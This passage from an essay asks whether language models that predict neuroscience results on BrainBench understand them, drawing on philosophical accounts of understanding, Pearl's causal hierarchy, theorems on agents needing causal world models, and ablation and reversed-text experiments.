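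Others find this too strict. *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation* (Verreault-Julien, 2019) argues that theoretical models can give understanding by showing how something could come about, even if they don't establish how it did. On this view, a system that laid out the three possibilities above, and what to expect under each, would already understand something.

Dellsén argues that understanding doesn't require explanation. In his view, a person understands a phenomenon by grasping a model of what it depends on and what it does not depend on, and understands it better as the model becomes more accurate and more comprehensive. One of his examples is an electron that goes left or right by pure chance. Nothing explains why it went left, but someone who knows this, and knows that the odds are even, understands the system better than someone still looking for a hidden cause.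 Another example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons keep to orbits of fixed size. Bohr used the orbits to explain the light that atoms give off. He assumed the orbits without explaining them, but the model still improved physicists' understanding of the atom.

Dellsén's account is the closest of the four to the working definition of understanding as a grasp of what a result depends on. For the mice, it requires a map that connects dose, receptor, cells, timing and freezing, and leaves out the colour of the cage. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that the account does not ensure that the dependencies are related to science in the right way. This might matter because a mouse's freezing score depends on the settings of the video-scoring software, and someone could know everything about that dependency without knowing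 anything about fear.

Picking the right abstract doesn't count as understanding under any of these accounts, but a system that can do it might also understand. Some people think a system that does it well enough must understand.

### The argument from the detective novel

The best-known version of that argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the murderer's name. "Predict that word," Sutskever says. To get it right, a reader has to have followed the clues and worked out who could have done it and why. Sutskever concludes that the better a system predicts the next word, the better it understands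 the text.

The example rests on a claim about compression. Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world", and the claim is that the most compact way to capture the statistics of text is to represent the process that produced it. He put the point more strongly when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". Applied to experiments, the argument would be roughly that a rule such as "silencing amygdala cells reduces fear" gets most results right. Once a model has learned all such rules, its remaining errors are the exceptions, and there are too many kinds of exception to learn one by one. A representation of how fear memories form would predict many of them at once, so training that keeps reducing the errors should eventually produce one.

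In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, the philosophers of science Ladyman and Nefdt accept that a model can predict successfully without capturing how things are really connected. Like Shmueli, they cite Earth-centred astronomy. But they add that realists take *persistent* success as a sign that a model has captured those connections. Kepler's model of the solar system, for example, was built to fit the positions of the planets, but it also implies that Venus and Mercury go through phases like the moon's. It would be odd for a model to keep getting such things right by luck.

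The other support for the argument is functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that what makes something a mental state is its causes and effects. On this view, understanding fear memory consists of being able to answer questions about it, spot mistakes, plan experiments and so on, so a system that could do all of this would fully understand it. Teachers assume something similar when they judge what students understand from what they say and do. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) turns the idea into a general framework, in which a tester specifies the questions, acceptable answers and acceptable explanations for a domain.

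The strongest form of the argument adopts Woodward's account. An answer to a what-if question is a prediction about an experiment that nobody has run. The person who relies on the barometer goes wrong by mispredicting what happens when someone pushes the needle. So a system that predicted the result of *every* possible experiment in a domain would pass Woodward's test, and it is hard to say what more anyone could demand, except perhaps that it tell us why. If that is right, understanding differs from ordinary predictive success only in covering a wider range of cases.

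This seems to me persuasive about an ideal predictor and much less so about real ones.

 

The murderer's name barely affects a model's average score. If ten characters are equally likely, the name carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of surprise. A model that has solved the crime and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 cuts this to 0.15 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens with an average of 3 bits each (a perplexity of 8), that reduces the total by about one part in 100,000. A model can therefore become much better at predicting text while remaining very bad at solving murders. Sutskever could reply that a training set contains a great many such words, and that they make up most of what is left to learn once a model has mastered grammar and style. That is plausible, but the argument is then about where training eventually leads, and a particular model may not have got there.

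Readers of detective novels can guess the murderer without following the clues. They know that the obvious suspect is usually innocent and that a minor character who keeps turning up is probably there for a reason. This knowledge of how authors write detective novels would be useless to a real detective. Similarly, someone who predicts experimental results from the way scientists write abstracts is relying on knowledge of scientific writing rather than an understanding of the domain.

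### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table. It behaves intelligently without being intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone. A table of experiments and their results would pose the same problem for the claim that understanding is just prediction.

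The usual answer is that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{1174}$ possible passages of 250 tokens, and the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those passages are gibberish, but there are far too many sensible ones to store, so a real system that handles open-ended questions must be doing something other than looking up answers.

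This reply does not refute Block, because his machine only has to be possible in principle. It is more useful for judging what a real system's success is evidence of. Even then, it does not rule out a system that uses a crude rule instead of a table, such as "Expect what similar studies found", which fits in a sentence and can be applied to any abstract.

Whether correct predictions are evidence of understanding depends on how the test cases are chosen. Suppose a result depends on 30 factors, each of which an experimenter can switch on or off, giving about a billion combinations. A table with a million entries would cover only about one in a thousand combinations drawn at random, so a system that predicted nearly all of them correctly could not be relying on such a table. Nor could it be relying on what researchers usually choose to test, since random draws ignore their choices. It would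 need a compact rule that gives the right result for any combination, and such a rule specifies what the result depends on. This test can't currently be run in neuroscience, because nobody knows the results of a thousand randomly chosen experiments in the field.

### The debate over language models

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense" and 49% disagreed. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter from October 2026, still calls the field "deeply divided".

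One objection is that words alone cannot supply meaning. The textbook cites Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, which people understand because they have felt one. Sutskever replies, in the *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* transcript, that information about the world slowly leaks into text. Models that had never seen an image still learned that red is more like orange than like blue. The objection seems weaker for predicting experiments than for understanding a tickle. Neuroscientists have never felt an amygdala cell fall silent either, and they know most experiments only from reading, although they do have physical experience of working with mice.

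A more serious objection is that correct predictions can come from shortcuts. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped give away the correct answers. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. Mitchell and Krakauer contrast such correlations with human concepts, which they describe as compressed mental models of causes. They compare the growth of human understanding to the progress from Ptolemy's circles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity. But they leave open whether correlations on a vast scale might amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, with AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure as a possible case.

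Recent critics dispute the inference from how models learn to what they have learned. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that knowing a model's task is to predict the next token tells us little about how it does so. They cite "grokking", in which a network that had seemed only to memorise its examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly, usually becoming simpler inside as this happens. They think that language models contain real understanding alongside crude shortcuts, so one should ask which a model is using for a given task. Part of their evidence comes from models' internals, which purely behavioural tests cannot examine.

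*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) also argues that a simple training goal does not imply a simple mind, and it discusses a case that shows how hard failures are to interpret. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. When a psychologist made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often still answered that the person expected chocolate. The model seemed to have memorised the test without being able to reason about beliefs. In 2025 other researchers found that many such errors disappeared if the story stated that the person could see the popcorn. The model may have been able to reason about beliefs but failed to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag.

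Sutskever later became more cautious. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he was puzzled that models did so well on benchmarks but much worse in practice, and he called their ability to generalise "inadequate".

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who dispute whether AI systems understand often disagree less about the evidence than about what understanding requires. A model's correct prediction of a new drug's effect will not persuade someone who thinks understanding requires sensation. The paper adds that clearer concepts cannot settle the question alone, and once people agree on a criterion such as Woodward's, experiments can show whether a system meets it.

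### Tests that the accounts imply

The accounts suggest five tests for a system that predicts results. Each has a way of going wrong.

| Test | Example with the mice | How a system could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about new interventions | The drug wears off before the lesson, so freezing should be normal | Its training data contains similar control experiments |
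| Indifference to irrelevant wording | Rewrite the abstract in another style; the prediction should stay the same | It always predicts the usual result |
| Transfer to related tasks | Predict the cells' electrical activity instead of the freezing | It has learned a separate pattern for each task |
| Correct explanation | Say why the mice froze less, and why restlessness is not the reason | It repeats an explanation from a textbook |
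| Knowing what cannot be predicted | Say which of two mice treated alike will freeze first | It answers "50%" to anything unfamiliar |

The tests on interventions and wording work best together, because a system that never changes its prediction would pass the wording test, and one that changes it after every edit would respond to every change of mechanism. A tester should therefore make small edits that change the mechanism and large edits that change only the wording, and check that the prediction changes only for the former. If a system misses a change of mechanism, as in the transparent bag example, the tester should state the consequence of the change outright and ask again, to find out whether the system lacks the mechanism or a piece of background knowledge.

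Galileo's derivation and Kepler's model were impressive because they transferred, giving correct answers to questions that differed from the ones they started with. As the new task gets further from the old one, a separate pattern is less likely to cover both, but a system with real though limited understanding is also more likely to fail.

Language models can easily write explanations, so a tester should check those explanations against the model's own predictions. If a model explains that a drug works through a certain receptor, it should also predict that the drug has no effect in mice without that receptor. If it still predicts the drug's usual drop in freezing, then the explanation, however good, played no part in the prediction. People may fail this check too, so a fair comparison would also give it to the specialists.

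The test on unpredictable outcomes follows from Dellsén's electron example. Scoring rules can reward a system for recognising chance. If a result has a 50% chance of occurring, a system that predicts 50% averages 1 bit of surprise, while one that predicts 90% averages about 1.74. But a system that predicts 50% because it has no information about the question gets the same score as one that recognises chance. To distinguish them, a tester can ask which further measurement would change the prediction. The right answer for the electron is that none would, while for the mice it might be a blood test showing how much of the drug each one absorbed.

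## When must an accurate predictor contain a causal model?

A system might pass any one of these five tests without understanding. But to keep predicting correctly however conditions changed, it would probably need to represent what causes what. Since 2024, researchers have formalized this idea in theorems that state what a system must get right before anyone can conclude that it contains a causal model. Accurate predictions of published experiments fall well short of what the theorems require.

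### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what seeing one thing suggests about another. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a customer who buys toothpaste being more likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if someone changed something, such as the price of the toothpaste. Woodward's what-if questions are mostly of this type. Counterfactual questions concern how a past case would have turned out if someone had acted differently.

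Patients who take a drug can do better than those who don't, even if giving it to everyone would make outcomes worse on average. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug that doctors give mainly to patients with high blood pressure. In this population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else.

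Taking the drug is associated with higher survival, since 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone were given the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. In counterfactual terms, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug.

The doctors in this example choose well. About 44% of their patients survive, more than would under either uniform policy. A system trained on their records would predict survival accurately as long as they kept choosing the same way, much as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

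### Why observations do not settle what an intervention would do

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data at one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next level up, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. For example, let $X$ be 1 when a certain group of cells in a mouse's brain is active, and let $Y$ be 1 when the mouse freezes. Suppose the cells are active and the mouse freezes in 40% of observations, neither happens in 40%, and each happens without the other in 10%.

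Two mechanisms could produce these numbers:

- **Direct cause.** The cells are active at random, half the time. The mouse's behaviour follows the cells with probability 0.8 and does the opposite otherwise.
- **Hidden cause.** A tone sounds at random, half the time. The cells are active exactly when it sounds. The mouse's behaviour follows the tone with probability 0.8, and the cells have no effect on it.

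Now an experimenter switches the cells on. Pearl writes this as $do(X=1)$, to distinguish it from merely seeing that $X$ is 1:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 0.8 \text{ under both mechanisms},$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if the cells cause freezing} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the tone causes both.} \end{cases}$$

If the hidden cause is the right explanation, switching on the cells does not affect the tone, so the mouse freezes as often as before. Watching a million more mice would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it would not show which mechanism is at work.

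Similarly, a predictor can be right about interventions without being right about counterfactuals. Suppose that experiments confirm the direct cause: 80% of mice freeze with the cells on and 20% with the cells off. These results could come from a population in which 80% of mice freeze only when the cells are on and the other 20% only when they are off. They could also come from one in which 60% freeze only when the cells are on, 20% always freeze and 20% never do. Both populations give the same averages in every experiment. But if a mouse froze with its cells on, the chance that it would also have frozen with them off is zero in the first population and one in four in the second. Nobody can check this for a given mouse, because that would require rerunning the same moment with the cells off.

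"Almost never" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having levels that collapse into each other. Exceptions exist, such as a system in which one variable copies another without noise.

Despite the theorem, researchers can learn about causes from observations if they add assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that they do this by excluding some causal models in advance, sometimes based on expert knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for the need for causal assumptions, "no causes-in, no causes-out". For example, someone who knew that no tone or other hidden factor affected both the cells and the mouse, and that freezing did not activate the cells, could infer the effect of an intervention directly from the observed 80%.

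### Papers already contain the interventions

The theorem doesn't prevent language models from predicting the effects of interventions. They learn associations between pieces of text, and much of that text describes interventions. If several papers report that switching on the cells made 80% of mice freeze, a model can learn to associate the description of the method with that result. Had the tone been the real cause, the papers would have reported 50%, and the model would have learned that instead. It would predict correctly in both cases without needing to represent tones, cells or what connects them to freezing.

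Predicting an experiment's result means answering a question about an intervention, but a system can often do this by association because scientists have already carried out the interventions. So the theorem gives no reason to expect language models to fail at such questions, or to credit them with a causal model when they succeed.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim, that language models "cannot be causal". An ordinary causal model has variables such as the activity of cells and the amount of freezing. The paper defines a "meta" causal model, whose variables encode facts about other causal models, such as the fact that these cells cause freezing. People who know such facts write them down, and the facts become correlated with one another in text. The paper conjectures that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it has picked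 up these correlations and is reciting what people already knew. Zečević and colleagues also tested models available at the time and concluded that they were weak even at reciting causal facts.

The conjecture explains some successes well, but it doesn't show that language models can only recite. It also has to be extended somewhat to cover BrainBench, where the test results were probably absent from the training data. A model that only recites could predict a new result only by repeating the results of similar experiments. Experiments are needed to determine how well a model can predict from such patterns in the literature.

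*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) takes a more optimistic view of learners that only watch or read during training. It argues that they can learn strategies for discovering causes, as well as causal facts, if they can intervene after training. For example, someone who had read many accounts of people testing switches one at a time to find the one that works a lamp could do the same with an unfamiliar panel. They could not find the right switch by recalling what they had read, because none of the accounts would cover that panel. The paper reports that explanations in the training data help learners acquire these strategies.

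Active learning can still be much more effective, and the paper leaves open whether its results would hold in practice without its simplifying assumptions. The argument also applies better to an AI system that runs experiments than to one taking a test like BrainBench, which doesn't let it run any. A test-taker could still use a learned habit of reasoning about described experiments, for example by checking whether a control group rules out a hidden cause.

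### Where recall and mechanism disagree

Combinations of treatments are a good place to tell recall from a grasp of the mechanism. Suppose that two drugs each reduce freezing by activating the same receptor, and that the reduction is proportional to the share of receptors activated. A cell has a limited number of receptors, so the effect levels off as the dose rises. Let $a$ be the dose of drug A, measured in units of the dose that occupies half the receptors when A is given alone, and define $b$ in the same way for drug B. Then

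$$E_A = \frac{a}{1+a}, \qquad E_B = \frac{b}{1+b}, \qquad E_{A+B} = \frac{a+b}{1+a+b}.$$

At $a = b = 1$, each drug alone produces 50% of the maximum effect. A predictor that stores both results and adds them predicts 100% for the combination. The true answer is 67%, because the drugs compete for the same receptors. The case where B is A under another brand name shows why adding must be wrong. Giving both drugs then doubles the dose of A, which raises the share of occupied receptors from a half to two thirds.

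Other mechanisms would produce the same single-drug results. If the drugs worked through separate pathways whose effects added up, the combination would prevent 100% of the freezing. If each drug independently prevented half of the freezing that the other left, the combination would prevent 75%. So even perfect knowledge of what each drug does alone is not enough to determine what they do together.

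The error can be worse than a matter of degree. Suppose that B occupies receptors without activating them. Tested alone, it does nothing. Adding the remembered effects gives 50% for the combination, but B takes up receptors that A needs, and the true figure is

$$\frac{a}{1+a+b} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A predictor could partly get round this by learning that a combination of drugs usually has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. That rule would be roughly right for two drugs that share a receptor but wrong for two that don't, so a tester should include both kinds of pair. Memorising every combination is as impractical as building Block's table, since twenty drugs have over a million combinations. The receptor formula covers them all using each drug's strength and whether it activates the receptor.

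Recall still helps, since a system might learn from one paper that A binds to the receptor and from another that B does. It then has to combine the two facts using the right rule.

### Proving that a system must have a causal model

For a long time, the best-known result of this kind was the good regulator theorem of 1970. People often cite it for the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The proof shows much less, because what the theorem calls a "model" could be a policy of doing the same thing whatever happens.

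Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove something closer to the popular claim. Their theorem concerns an agent that receives some information, makes a decision and earns a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Making a prediction counts as a decision. The agent's regret, $\delta$, is how far its average score falls below the best achievable. Someone then intervenes on the system and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must decide again without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects.

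If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, then for almost all tasks its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the score, including variables the agent never observes. If its regret never exceeds a small $\delta$, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in that model's probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the model may lack causal links too weak to matter at that level of regret. Conversely, anyone with an approximate causal model can work out decisions with low regret.

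The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Go back to the mice, and let $p$ be the unknown probability that a mouse freezes when an experimenter switches the cells on. A predictor bets on whether the mouse will freeze and earns one point if it is right. The tester describes a gamble: with probability $q$ the experimenter will switch the cells on, and otherwise the experimenter will do something that rules out freezing. The overall chance of freezing is $qp$. A perfect predictor bets against freezing when $q$ is small and switches when $qp$ reaches a half:

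$$q_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{2p}.$$

If the cells cause freezing, $p$ is 0.8 and the predictor switches at 0.625, but if the tone causes both, $p$ is 0.5 and the predictor never gains by switching. The tester can therefore calculate $p$ from the bets alone and distinguish two mechanisms that no amount of passive observation could. Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure with other interventions, one variable at a time, until they have recovered the whole model.

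A tester can estimate $p$ less exactly from an imperfect predictor. With a regret of up to 0.05, the predictor could switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656 when $p$ is 0.8, so the tester's estimate would fall between 0.76 and 0.84, which still rules out 0.5. In a simulation with 1,000 small random environments, Richens and Everitt allowed a regret of 30% of the difference in value between the agent's two options, and their method still found the right causal structure about 90% of the time.

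The theorem implies that if observational data fit both the direct cause and the hidden cause, no method of training on those data alone can guarantee low regret when someone intervenes. Such a guarantee would require information the data lack. Published experiments are better training material because they can contain this information.

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model. The agent in their proof is nearly the ideal predictor from the argument about Woodward's account. But the theorem only shows that someone could calculate the causal model from the agent's decisions. A gigantic table listing the best bet for every possible gamble would also satisfy the theorem, and that table would be another version of Block's machine. The theorem therefore doesn't show how the system stores the causal information or whether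 it uses anything we would recognise as a model.

### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent needs to know to achieve many different goals in one environment. They define a world model as the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state completely, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities stay fixed. The agent's chance of achieving any sequence of up to $n$ subgoals must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

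The proof again relies on a forced choice. The tester asks the agent to try one action in one state many times, and to commit beforehand to one of two outcomes: that the action will lead to a particular next state at most $r$ times, or that it will do so more than $r$ times. As $r$ increases, a good agent switches from "more" to "at most" near the middle of the range of likely counts, and this reveals the probability $P$. The error in the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

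$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Long plans require accurate knowledge because small errors compound. For $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.19 for sequences of 11 subgoals and 0.06 for 101. Even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one reveals $P$ to within 0.08 if it can handle 101 subgoals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. It has to identify the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

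Under the 2025 theorem, an agent needs less causal knowledge than under the 2024 one. It can be perfect at every goal without knowing whether one feature of the present state causes another or the reverse, as long as it knows how its actions change the state. Only altering the environment itself would expose this gap in its knowledge. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan, or establish what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

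Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 result to agents that choose partly at random, so an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to agents whose decisions affect the environment. It also uses the converse, planning for changed conditions by treating each change as an intervention on a causal model.

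*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average, not on every task. This is more realistic, since real systems do well on most tasks and fail completely on a few. Richens and colleagues had already seen signs that a low average might be enough. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and could recover each agent's world model with a low average error even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

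### Do tests of outcome prediction meet the conditions?

BrainBench meets the easy conditions of the 2024 theorem and misses the demanding ones.

| Condition | Does BrainBench meet it? |
|---|---|
| The prediction does not affect the result | Yes |
| The best answer depends on how the system works | Yes |
| The predictor knows what the experimenter changed | Mostly, since the abstract describes the methods |
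| Regret is low for interventions on every relevant variable, and for random mixtures of them | No. Each item covers one study, and the next usually concerns a different system |
| Regret is low in every case | No. The score is an average over 200 items |

The main obstacle is the limited range of interventions, not the size of the models' errors. An accuracy of 81.4% means an average regret of at most 0.186. If a predictor's regret stayed within that limit for every gamble about the mice, the tester's estimate of $p$ would fall between 0.67 and 0.98 when the cells cause freezing, and would be at most 0.61 when the tone does, so the tester could still tell the two mechanisms apart.

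Adding thousands of items from the literature would not solve this if each still came from a different system. It also would not remove the effect of researchers' choices about what to study. The 2024 theorem covers changes that someone makes to the system, not changes in which experiments researchers run.

The two-choice format is another limitation. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to questions about whether something will happen need not reveal the underlying probabilities. For example, the best answer is "less" whether mice freeze less in 60% of such experiments or in 95%. Nayebi's remedy is to ask whether the probability is above each of several thresholds, such as 15% and 25%. With ten evenly spaced thresholds and perfect answers, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. A model tested on BrainBench does produce a graded quantity, the gap in perplexity,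 but the accuracy score doesn't depend on its size.

Nayebi shows that if a system's memory treats two situations as identical when the right bets are opposite, the system must get at least one bet wrong. This is a good reason to test predictors on pairs of experiments that differ in one mechanism and have opposite results. A high score shows only that the predictor makes the distinctions the test requires, and a test without such pairs requires few of them.

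A predictor may contain a causal model even if its test doesn't require one, since the theorems don't cover systems that don't meet their conditions. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many domains favors learning a causal model, because nothing else would work as well in all of them. Sutskever reaches much the same conclusion from an argument about compression. But this effect is weaker when the data are less varied, and for a group of cells that appears in three papers, memorizing the results is probably easier than learning a causal model.

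## How much of the accuracy comes from patterns spread through the literature?

A predictor can score well on BrainBench without a causal model, so patterns in published results might be enough to explain the models' accuracy. Luo and colleagues investigated this by removing parts of the abstracts given to the models. They also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers, so they knew exactly what text these models had learned from.

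### Removing the context

The models did much worse when they received only the sentences with an altered result. For the invented amygdala item, a model would have to choose between "the mice froze less" and "the mice froze more" without any mention of which cells the experimenters silenced. When an abstract had several altered sentences, the researchers scored each one separately and took the average.

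In another test, the researchers swapped sentences between abstracts from the same subfield, so that a result appeared next to text from other studies. The models still had plenty of neuroscience text, but not the background and methods that belonged to the result. They did worse than with intact abstracts and better than with single sentences. Luo and colleagues published both results as bar charts without exact values, so only the order is clear.

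The swap helps show how specific the useful information is. If a model has learned that studies in a subfield mostly report decreases, it can apply this pattern whenever it can identify the subfield, even from the wrong abstract. But to apply the pattern that silencing amygdala cells reduces freezing, it needs the information that the experimenters silenced those cells. The models therefore seem to use both broad patterns and details of the particular study. Literature patterns, framing cues and a causal model could each explain why those details matter.

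The single-sentence test probably exaggerates the importance of background and methods, because a whole abstract also combines evidence from several altered sentences. Suppose an abstract has three altered sentences, and a model has an independent 65% chance of being right about each. Scoring the sentences separately gives an average of 65%, but a majority vote would be right about 72% of the time. Testing single sentences would therefore lower accuracy somewhat even if the background and methods were useless. Swapped sentences can also mislead a model, which would make the correct context look more valuable than it is.

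Luo and colleagues do give figures for a related analysis, in which they followed one model through each abstract and checked which version had the lower perplexity up to each point.

| Point in the abstract | Share of items on which the model favours the true version |
|---|---|
| First token that differs | 71% |
| End of the first altered sentence | 74% |
| End of the abstract | 83% |

The 71% figure is the closest of these to pure outcome prediction, because at that point the model has processed the background and methods but almost none of the altered text. The rest of the sentence adds 3 percentage points, and the rest of the abstract adds another 9. That gain may come partly from further predictions about the same experiment and partly from how well the reported findings fit together, which a reader could judge without being able to predict any of them. The experts also saw whole abstracts,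 so they had the same help.

Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for passages that the models predicted well but an ordinary compression program could not shrink much. The Gettysburg Address fitted this description, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the method failed to distinguish papers known to be in the training data from papers known not to be. Items published earlier in 2023 were no easier for the models than later ones, and models trained only on papers up to 2022 still did well, which is better evidence against memorisation.

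### Training on neuroscience papers alone

Large language models learn from so much text that their accuracy could come from almost anywhere, including reasoning skills picked up outside science. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, tested whether the neuroscience literature alone would be enough for accurate predictions. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 design. It has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the smallest model in the main BrainBench comparison. They trained it on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience abstracts and articles, compared with about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2.

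The small model scored 63%, almost the same as the experts' 63.4%. A model of the same design trained on general web pages did worse, even though it had about seven times as much training text. Further training on the neuroscience papers raised the web-trained model's score to 63.5%.

To reach 63%, the small model also needed a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-2's usual tokenizer was built for web text and tends to break technical terms into pieces. The researchers built one from neuroscience papers, and it kept more names of brain regions and neurotransmitters whole. About 25% of its vocabulary was related to neuroscience, compared with 12% for the original. Training from scratch on the same papers worked less well without it. The new tokenizer probably made it easier for a small model to learn which technical terms go with which results, though it added no facts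 about the brain.

A test of 200 items is too small to show that the model is exactly as accurate as the experts. The standard error of a 63% score is about 3.4 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on a much larger set of similar items could plausibly be from 56% to 70%. The result is more convincing alongside those of other models, which Luo and colleagues report in their supplement.

| Model | Parameters | Main training text | BrainBench accuracy |
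|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 124 million | Neuroscience papers | 63% |
| GPT-2, large | 774 million | Neuroscience papers | 72% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | General text | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | General text, selected for quality | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 main models | 6.7 to 180 billion | Mostly general text | 81.4% |

The large GPT-2 did about as well as TinyLlama, which has more parameters but no special training in neuroscience. Luo and colleagues conclude that both a model's size and the quality of its training text matter. They credit Phi-3's high score to Microsoft's careful choice of text. But Phi-3 came out in April 2024, after the test abstracts appeared, so it is harder to rule out that Phi-3 had seen some of them.

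When Luo and colleagues further trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, on the same 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience, its accuracy rose by only 3%. It had presumably already learned most of the information in those papers that would help on this test.

The six chat models in the main comparison scored about 3 percentage points lower than the versions they were trained from. Luo and colleagues suspect that training models to hold conversations interferes with scientific inference. A simpler explanation is that this training makes the models' probabilities match published text less closely, which lowers their scores on a test based on perplexity.

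### Training on reversed text

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on reversed text, in which "fear memory" became "yromem raef", and tested them on reversed BrainBench items. These models did slightly better than models trained on normal text, though the difference could easily be chance, and the largest again beat the experts. One would expect the models to have trouble with reversed text if they predicted results by following an argument from background to methods to findings.

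The reversed spelling matters less than it seems to, because a language model receives each token as a number, so before training "raef" is as unfamiliar to it as "fear". The reversed order is more interesting, because a backward model receives the conclusion first, then the results, then the methods, so it never predicts a result from the methods.

It can still choose the right abstract because of a basic rule of probability:

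$$P(\text{methods}) \times P(\text{result} \mid \text{methods}) = P(\text{result}) \times P(\text{methods} \mid \text{result}).$$

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 studies of fear silence amygdala cells, and that 30 of these report less freezing and 10 report more. Across all 1,000 studies, 300 report less freezing and 200 report more. A forward model that has learned these frequencies gives silencing with less freezing a probability of $0.04 \times 0.75 = 0.03$, and silencing with more freezing $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$. A backward model, which starts from the result, computes the same probabilities as $0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.03$ and $0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$. When the cells are silenced, both models assign less freezing three times the probability of more freezing.

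*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* proves in general that if a model has learned the true probabilities, a passage has the same perplexity whether the model processes its tokens forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order. So a predictor can do well on BrainBench by knowing how often methods and results occur together, without knowing which produces which. Similarly, someone can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow without knowing which causes the other. But a causal model would also imply these probabilities, so success in both directions doesn't show that the predictor lacks a causal model.

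The same paper corrects two errors in the original experiment. The models had no marker for the start of a passage, so the forward models' scores left out the first token and the backward models' scores left out the last. The backward models also had their own tokenizer, which split the text differently. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained 27 new models on identical tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. Forward and backward models again did about equally well on BrainBench, and their perplexities on other neuroscience text correlated above 0.99.

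The models trained on scrambled text, in which the tokens of every passage were jumbled in the same fixed order, had much higher perplexities. The researchers could not test these models on BrainBench because most abstracts are shorter than the scrambled passages. Real models learn more easily when related words are near each other, so the jumbling raised perplexity even though in theory it should have made no difference. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together, which is probably why it does so little harm.

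Luo and colleagues describe language models as general pattern learners and warn against treating their success with language as evidence that they process it the way people do.

### Which items are hard

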